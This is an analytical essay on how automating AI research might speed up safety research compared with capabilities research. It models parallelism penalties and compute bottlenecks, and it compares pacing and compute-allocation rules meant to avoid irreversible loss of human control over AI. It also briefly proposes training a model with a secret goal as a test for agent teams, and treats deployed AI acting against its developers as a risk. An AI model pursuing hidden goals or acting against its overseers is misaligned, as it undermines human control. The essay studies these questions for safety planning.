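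In a harder test that hides the score from the agents, experimenters could train a model to pursue a secret goal and ask groups of agents to discover it. Each group could submit only one report, so its members would have to judge each other's evidence without feedback. Experimenters should measure the time until the group commits to an answer and count wrong answers as failures. If λ were much lower on this task than on weak-to-strong supervision with the same agents, that would be the first direct evidence that the lack of a score makes safety research harder to divide among agents. A planted goal may still be easier to find than one that develops by accident in ordinary training.

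## What the penalty implies for the speedup of each field

The formula for more and faster copies shows how much a difference between λ_C and λ_S would matter. With m times the research labour, and each researcher working s times as fast, a field's speedup is:

speedup = s · m^λ

In the examples here, λ_C is 0.7, the value in Davidson's model. No source gives a value for λ_S, so the 0.4 used here is illustrative. The staff numbers and copy counts are also illustrative, except where the text names a source.

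If both fields grow to 1,000 times their present labour and the copies work at human speed, capabilities research goes about 126 times as fast as before and safety research about 16 times. If the copies also think 30 times as fast and nothing else slows them down, both numbers rise thirtyfold, so capabilities research still speeds up about eight times as much as safety research. This factor of eight is m^(λ_C − λ_S), which depends heavily on two uncertain exponents. If λ_C were 0.6 instead of 0.7 and λ_S were 0.5 instead of 0.4, the factor would be only about 2.

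### The same copies, different starting sizes

A laboratory probably wouldn't multiply its workforce in both fields by the same number, because safety research starts out much smaller. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which means a few hundred people.

Suppose that 300 people work on safety and 5,000 on capabilities, and that 30,000 copies join each group. Safety labour grows from 300 to 30,300, or 101 times, while capabilities labour grows from 5,000 to 35,000, or 7 times. The speedups are:

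- safety: 101^0.4 = 6.3
- capabilities: 7^0.7 = 3.9

Safety research speeds up more than capabilities research despite its heavier penalty, because the same number of copies increases labour a hundredfold in safety and sevenfold in capabilities. This advantage shrinks as the number of copies rises, because each further doubling of labour multiplies the speed of capabilities research by 1.62 and that of safety research by 1.32.

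| Copies added to each field | Safety speedup | Capabilities speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 200,000 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 41 |

The result also depends on who counts as a safety researcher. If the field starts with 1,000 people instead of 300, then 30,000 copies speed it up only 3.9 times, the same speedup as in capabilities research.

A field can speed up a great deal and still be too slow. Suppose that, at the old pace, capabilities research would take 10 years to produce a dangerous system, and safety research would take 40 years to make such a system safe. Speedups of 3.9 for capabilities and 6.3 for safety would shorten those times to 2.6 and 6.3 years. Safety research would still finish almost four years late, despite speeding up more. To finish in time, it would need a speedup at least four times that of capabilities research, because it started with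 four times as many years of work.

### Dividing a fixed number of copies

The gain from each additional copy falls as a field grows. One more copy raises a field's speedup by about:

λ · speedup / labour

In the example above, the first 1,000 copies add 0.80 to the speedup of safety research and 0.14 to that of capabilities research. Once each field has 30,000 copies, another 1,000 add about 0.08 to the speedup of either. Each speedup is a multiple of that field's own old pace, so equal gains don't mean that an even split is best.

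The important outcome in the imagined race is which field finishes first. The table shows four ways to divide 60,000 copies between the two fields. The top row gives safety 6% of the copies. That was roughly safety's share of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

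| Copies on safety | Copies on capabilities | Safety speedup | Capabilities speedup | Years until safety work is done | Years until dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | 56,400 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 52,000 | 8,000 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

Going from an even split to 52,000 copies on safety makes safety research only 24% faster, but it halves the speed of capabilities research. Once safety has a large share of the copies, moving more of them to safety helps mainly by slowing capabilities research.

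At some point, more copies may not speed up safety research. If its tools and reviewers can handle only 10,000 copies at a time, its speedup stops at 4.1. The laboratory could then rent the remaining chips to customers without slowing safety research. Slowing capabilities research also hinders safety research that needs to study newer models, and a rival laboratory may not slow down.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a laboratory divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, the pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its compute. Half of all safety learning comes from studying deployed models and needs no dedicated compute, while the other half rises with the square root of safety compute. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore raises the rate of safety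 learning by only about a fifth. These relationships are assumptions, and their exponents describe computing power rather than the number of researchers.

In the model, moving compute from capabilities research to safety research can also do harm. Part of the danger grows with each month a laboratory spends at a given level of capability, because an AI in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. If safety research taught the laboratory nothing, slowing capabilities research would only prolong that exposure. But if safety research is productive, the slowdown also gives it more time before each new level, which can outweigh the extra exposure.

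Gan finds that a laboratory should generally use compute for safety early, when it can reduce more of the danger still ahead. Whether to take that compute from customers or from capabilities research depends on how much customers would lose by waiting for better models and for the chips that capabilities research will eventually free up. In Gan's main scenario, taking it from capabilities research loses less once that research uses more than 64% of the laboratory's compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes compute for free users and some safety work, so the share for capabilities research could be below 64%.

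Some proposals would change the division of compute much more. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. By Gan's formulas, cutting the capabilities share from 50% to 5% would slow capabilities research to about a third of its pace, while raising the safety share from 5% to 25% would make safety learning about 1.6 times as fast. As in the table, the capabilities slowdown contributes more than the safety speedup.

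Such a rule is hard to enforce because much research serves both purposes. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish most of the work that counts as safety research. A company that used this compute for capabilities would then pay for research that also benefits its competitors.

### Experiment compute as a second limit

The examples so far have included only labour as an input, but AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. If the number of copies grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, each copy would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments.

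Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour L and experiment compute K into a single quantity of research effort, F, before the parallelism exponent applies. In the notation used here:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · F^λ, where F = (α · L^q + (1 − α) · K^q)^(1/q) and q = 1 − 1/η

- α is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1.
- η (eta) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute with more thought, or the other way round.

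If η is above 1, enough thinking can replace any missing experiments, for instance through better designs and smaller tests. If η is below 1, research effort has a limit that only more compute can raise. If η is exactly 1, the formula simplifies to F = L^α · K^(1−α). The table shows what happens if labour grows 1,000-fold and compute stays the same, with an illustrative α of 0.5.

| Elasticity η | Speedup at λ = 0.7 | Speedup at λ = 0.4 |
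|---|---|---|
| Research needs no compute | 126 | 16 |
| 2.58 | 58 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When compute is the tighter limit, the parallelism exponent has little effect on the speedup. At an elasticity of 0.5, the two fields speed up by almost the same small amount, even though their exponents are very different.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate η from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies respond to a falling price by buying far more compute per employee, compute is probably a good substitute for labour. This method gave an η of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

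But the largest models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the best current model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments it could support, they estimated η at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative η, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and when η is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

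So the same data support almost opposite conclusions. The dataset is also small, with 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimates describe AI companies as a whole, and nobody has made a separate estimate for safety research.

### Which field compute limits more

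Compute probably limits capabilities research more than safety research. Many capabilities results count only once they work in a large training run, while much safety research studies existing models, and safety theory needs almost no chips. Anthropic has said that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of compute understates the effort spent on it, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gave alignment theory 10 out of 10 for being limited by labour rather than compute, and gave research on better algorithms for pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) 2.1.

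This difference could cancel the whole parallelism gap. At η = 1 with fixed compute, the speedup from m times the labour is m^(αλ). Suppose α is 0.5 for capabilities research and 0.9 for safety research, while λ is still 0.7 for capabilities and 0.4 for safety. A thousandfold increase in labour then speeds up capabilities research by a factor of 11 and safety research by a factor of 12.

On the other hand, the AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs a lot of compute, both for experiments and for monitoring models in use. If α were 0.5 for safety as well, the same increase in labour would make safety research only 4 times as fast. This probably applies to work on training methods for safer models, which needs training runs just as capabilities research does.

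Safety research could also run short of compute because it grows by a larger factor than capabilities research. If 30,000 copies join 300 people and the number of experiment chips stays the same, each researcher has about 1% of the compute each person had before, compared with 14% if the copies join 5,000 people. A laboratory that gives safety research many more copies therefore also has to give it many more chips for experiments.

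Cunningham and colleagues treat experiment compute and inference compute, which runs the copies, as separate possible bottlenecks. A laboratory can move chips between the two. At η = 1, it gets the most research from a fixed stock of chips by using a share α to run copies and the rest for experiments. With the values above, that share is half in capabilities research and 90% in safety research, so the same number of chips would run more copies in safety research.

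Compute probably limits large-scale capabilities research more than it limits theory, behaviour studies and most interpretability. There is little reason to expect safety research that trains large models to have an advantage over capabilities research. Whether safety research speeds up more overall depends on which kinds of safety research turn out to matter.

### Published estimates of the speedup

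The published estimates mostly concern capabilities research. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden consider a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

One of their calculations uses λ = 0.6 and gives labour a share of 0.5, with compute fixed and η = 1. They apply the parallelism penalty only to the number of copies:

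- 30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 2.8
- 30 times the thinking speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5
- both together: about 15

Without the compute limit, the speedup would be 30 × 30^0.6, or about 231. So the parallelism penalty cuts the theoretical maximum from 900 to 231, and the compute limit then cuts it to 15.

Davidson and Houlden also used surveys. Five researchers' direct answers imply software progress about 10 times as fast. Their estimates of the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, imply a factor of 28. Another method, based on researchers' guesses that a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them by 40%, gave a factor of 21. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements by then. Their scenario leaves out pauses for safety checks or human review.

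Nobody has published the same calculation for safety research. With illustrative values of 0.4 for λ_S and 0.9 for the labour share, the speedup would be about 73, compared with 15 for capabilities research. With a labour share of 0.5, it would be about 11. Thinking speed accounts for most of the difference, because a field that needs few experiments benefits much more from it. Both safety figures assume that work is not delayed by a backlog of unchecked results.

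Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute:

| Company | Staff | Working time | Quality of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 | 1 week | None above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | 1 year | As at a leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | All world-class |

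Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, so its progress should be at least about 10 times as fast, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why more labour stops helping at just the amount today's companies have.

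The comparison includes a parallelism penalty that grows with the number of employees. The penalty is roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the fivefold increase in staff and the fiftyfold increase that follows each make progress about three times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that the copies' lack of variety is no longer a serious problem.

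*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) mentions several ways in which the two steps might differ. For example, people can hardly start a project in a week, so SlowCorp may be worse off than its lack of time alone suggests. Companies may also have a balance of labour and compute that suits them now, so losing labour would hurt more than gaining it would help. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without a sign that the field works only within a narrow range. A reader replied in the paper's discussion that the real limit may be the number of experiments close to the largest current size, and that this number has not grown. The same disagreement separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

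*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) is the only forecast that compares the two fields directly. It predicts the order in which research areas will speed up tenfold, but not the dates. It drew on ratings by its author and three AI models and on one pilot interview with a researcher, but not on a panel of experts.

Capabilities areas scored 6.45 out of 10 on average for how easily AI could speed them up, and safety areas averaged 5.21, but the two groups overlapped. Tools that help models work as agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Better pre-training algorithms scored 5.37 because they need so much compute, which put them below interpretability, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities.

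These scores can't be converted into speedups. Capabilities ranks first mainly because its results are easier to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) likewise warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure.

That advantage may not last. One commenter on the forecast pointed out that testing an AI system on week-long tasks takes at least a week to give a clear result, so feedback in capabilities research will slow down as models take on longer tasks. Safety researchers already rely on substitutes for the real test, many of which are short.

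## Safety and capabilities when the number of copies keeps growing

The examples so far fixed the number of copies in advance. But advances in capabilities research let the same chips run more copies. Some of these can work on safety, so safety research speeds up too. It still may not keep up, because capabilities research also speeds up, leaving less and less time for safety research.

### Two linked equations

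Li and colleagues describe this situation with two equations. The laboratory always gives a share θ (theta) of its copies to safety research and the rest to capabilities research:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β_C) · ((1 − θ) · k · A)^λ_C

dS/dt = c_S · S^(1−β_S) · (θ · k · A)^λ_S

A is the level of capabilities, and k · A is the number of copies. S is the level of safety, meaning how well the laboratory can align, control and monitor its AI systems. Capabilities research increases its own workforce by raising A, but safety research does not, because S has no effect on the number of copies.

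ε (epsilon) is the difference λ_C − β_C. If ε is above zero, r is above 1 and A becomes infinite at a finite date, which Li and colleagues call the blow-up. Li and colleagues get ε = 0.39 from Chan and colleagues' exponents, λ_C = 1.40 and β_C = 1.01.

To allow for safety problems getting harder, it helps to measure safety progress by B = S^β_S. On this scale the difficulty cancels out, and the rate of progress depends only on the number of copies:

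dB/dt = β_S · c_S · (θ · k · A)^λ_S

Each doubling of A takes 2^−ε times as long as the one before, which is 24% less time at ε = 0.39. It also doubles the number of safety copies, which makes B rise 2^λ_S times as fast. So from one doubling of A to the next, the gain in B changes by a factor of 2^(λ_S − ε):

- At λ_S = 0.3, the factor is 0.94. Each doubling of A brings 6% less safety progress than the last, and all the doublings up to the blow-up bring only about 17 times as much as the first.
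- At λ_S = 0.5, the factor is 1.08. Each doubling brings 8% more than the last, so safety progress has no limit.

Li and colleagues proved in the first part of their theorem that when A becomes infinite, S stays finite if λ_S is below ε and becomes infinite if λ_S is at least ε.

The second part of the theorem compares how fast S and A grow. When λ_S is above ε, B eventually grows in proportion to A^(λ_S − ε), and S therefore in proportion to:

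A^((λ_S − ε)/β_S)

S keeps pace with A only if this exponent is at least 1, which means that λ_S − β_S is at least ε. If λ_S − β_S is below ε, the ratio S/A shrinks towards zero. If it equals ε, the ratio settles at a constant, and if it is above ε, the ratio grows without limit. The table gives examples for ε = 0.39.

| λ_S | β_S | What happens to safety | Eventual increase in S when A rises 1,000-fold |
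|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | any value | Stays finite | almost none |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | Grows without limit but falls ever further behind | 2.1 times |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | Keeps pace | 1,000 times |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | Pulls ahead | about 45,000 times |

In the last two rows, safety has a heavier parallelism penalty (λ_S is only half of λ_C), but it still keeps pace or pulls ahead because its problems get harder much more slowly. Nobody has measured β_S. It might be low because safety research is a small, young field with easy discoveries left, or high because each new model brings new problems.

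### The effect of the safety share

Except when λ_S − β_S exactly equals ε, the share θ has no effect on which of these outcomes occurs. That doesn't make the share unimportant, since a laboratory needs enough safety at the capability level it has actually reached, long before anything becomes infinite. The equations imply that the gain in B by the time A reaches a given level is proportional to:

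θ^λ_S / (1 − θ)^λ_C

At λ_S = 0.5 and λ_C = 1.40, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes this gain 3.1 times as large. The extra safety copies contribute a factor of 2.2, and slower capabilities research contributes a factor of 1.4. Li and colleagues likewise warn that their theorem does not show that fixed safety spending is useless.

### How far the result holds

The comparison between S and A depends on how safety is measured. Replacing S with S^k divides β_S by k, even though the research is the same. With k = 10, β_S in the second row of the table would fall from 1.01 to 0.101, so λ_S − β_S would be 0.399, just above ε, and safety would appear to pull ahead. A does not have this problem because the number of copies fixes its scale. Only the first part of the theorem, on whether S stays finite, holds regardless of how safety is measured.

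We can't tell even from that part whether a laboratory will be safe, because the model has no required level of safety and no deadline for reaching it. A finite S could be enough, and an S that grows without limit could reach the required level too late.

The value of 1.40 for λ_C also leaves out any parallelism penalty in capabilities research. If both capabilities exponents were halved, ε would be 0.195, and safety research with λ_S = 0.3 would grow without limit instead of stalling. In this model, a penalty in capabilities research therefore helps safety research by giving it more time between doublings of A.

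The model also sets no limit on how many copies can work in parallel. If safety research could use only a fixed number of copies, perhaps because people have to review the results, B would rise at a constant rate and S would be finite at the blow-up for any λ_S. A similar limit in capabilities research could prevent the blow-up, and a fixed wait before new models join the research would also prevent it.

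The blow-up may not happen. Tadepalli finds that AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips in 49% of simulations. That acceleration requires both efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do to rise fast enough. If ε is zero or negative, the same formula for the growth of S applies, and safety research never stalls, though it can still fall behind.

Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations. In another version of their model, improvements arrive at random times, so the date of the blow-up is uncertain even when the exponents are known exactly. If each improvement doubles A, the blow-up comes about 10 to 32 months after the start in 90% of cases. A safety measure that takes a year to prepare would be too late 14% of the time, even if the laboratory began work on it immediately.

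### Moving more copies out of capabilities research

A constant safety share delays the blow-up but does not prevent it. At λ_C = 1.40, for example, giving half the copies to safety makes the blow-up take 2.6 times as long. To prevent it, a laboratory has to keep raising the share of copies that do something other than capabilities research.

Li and colleagues consider a laboratory that keeps a share (A/A_0)^−γ of its copies on capabilities research, where A_0 is the starting level of A and γ (gamma) sets how quickly the share shrinks as A grows. The number of capabilities copies then grows in proportion to A^(1−γ) instead of A. The blow-up still happens if γ is below 1 − 1/r, where r is the returns ratio for capabilities research. If γ equals 1 − 1/r, A grows exponentially, and if γ is higher, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

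The table gives the share of copies that a laboratory must move out of capabilities research to turn the blow-up into exponential growth. The first column of results uses Li and colleagues' exponents, and the second uses Tadepalli's central estimate of r.

| Level of A compared with today | Share to move at r = 1.39 | Share to move at r = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 47% | 14% |
| 1,000 times | 85% | 36% |

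These shares are large, but the number of capabilities copies still rises. At r = 1.39 and 1,000 times as many copies as today, the remaining 15% would be about 146 times as many copies as the laboratory started with.

Preventing the blow-up does not ensure that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Li and colleagues give an example with λ_C = 2, β_C = 1, λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2. The laboratory eventually moves almost all its copies to safety research, and A grows only exponentially. But S grows as the square root of A, so a hundredfold increase in capabilities eventually brings a tenfold increase in safety.

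Moving the copies still helps a lot. With exponential growth, S is eventually proportional to A^(λ_S/β_S), so S keeps pace with A if λ_S is at least β_S. In the earlier case with λ_S = 0.5 and β_S = 1.01, a thousandfold increase in A would multiply safety by about 31, compared with 2.1 under a constant share.

### Pacing development when safety productivity is unknown

Slowing capabilities research is useful if safety researchers make good use of the extra time, but nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who has to choose a pacing rule without knowing this. The danger in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

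Gan measures safety knowledge by how much it reduces danger, so progress can be counted in definite units, such as halvings of the danger from all later models. Slowing down does not by itself change the danger from each step to a stronger model, and it prolongs exposure to the current model. It therefore reduces the total danger only if the laboratory learns enough about safety in the meantime.

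The numbers in the main scenario are based on judgements from the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the project's judgement that careful regulation would cut this chance to 40%. With that productivity, a month of safety research using 5% of the laboratory's compute removes 8.3% of all later danger.

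More compute speeds up safety research only modestly in this scenario, which uses the same square-root formula for safety learning as Gan's model for dividing compute, so 20 times the safety share gives 2.74 times the learning. Li and colleagues assume that safety research benefits from every new copy, but in Gan's main scenario it depends only on safety's share of compute, so growth in total compute doesn't speed it up.

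#### Two promises that may conflict

Suppose the regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 5% a month, and that no advance in capabilities will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows, so the laboratory needs to halve the danger 5.8 times. With all its compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

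A heavier penalty in safety research would make this harder. If the exponent on safety's share of compute were 0.3 instead of 0.5 and nothing else changed, the laboratory would need about 27 months. It could not then keep both promises if productivity were below about 91% of the assumed value.

Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. The laboratory spends a year with all its compute on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then its total compute has quadrupled, so capabilities research needs 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety research can use the rest. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

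Customers receive no service for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of learning reduces the loss to 4.1% and also leaves a risk of 8%.

#### Six rules compared

Gan also compared six simpler rules under ten assumptions about safety research:

- Compute floors set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research.
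- A pause with safety research stops capabilities research and moves its compute to safety.
- A pause for customers stops both kinds of research and gives all compute to customers.
- A risk ceiling makes the laboratory slow down whenever the monthly danger would exceed a limit.
- A model lag lets the laboratory use only older models for its capabilities research.
- A safety floor moves compute from customers to safety research without slowing capabilities.

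The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the 75% chance of catastrophe under three of these assumptions. A negative number means the rule raises the risk. Gan adjusted every rule except the safety floor to delay development by up to a year.

| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research also speeds up as total compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|
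| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause with safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Pause for customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.6 |
| Risk ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Model lag | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |
| Safety floor | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |

Compute floors and the pause with safety research reduce the risk under all ten assumptions because they move compute to safety early. The risk ceiling works best when safety research benefits from growing compute, as in Li and colleagues' model, but it can increase the risk when safety research is weak. The ceiling slows development mostly near the end, when the current model is already dangerous, so the laboratory is exposed to that danger for more months and learns little in that time.

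If safety research achieved nothing, even compute floors would raise the risk by 5.4 points. An early 12-month pause would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the laboratory would have more compute afterwards and pass through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that a faster pace does not make each step more dangerous.

The best time for a pause depends on how well early safety research carries over to later models. In the main scenario, pausing at the start is best. If half of the knowledge became obsolete and the strongest models made safety research three times as productive, the best time would be about nine months in. But the later pause would lower the risk by only 3 points more than an immediate one.

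Safety research can also get more compute without delaying capabilities. In the companion paper on dividing compute, Gan considers taking it from customers, mostly early on, so that they receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months. This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with.

All these results assume that laboratories follow the rules. A risk ceiling requires outside assessors to measure the danger itself. Compute floors require them only to check how a laboratory uses its chips, which is easier unless the research serves both safety and capabilities. When Gan tested a case in which a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities, compute floors still lowered the risk by 58.6 points, while the risk ceiling raised it by 23.9.
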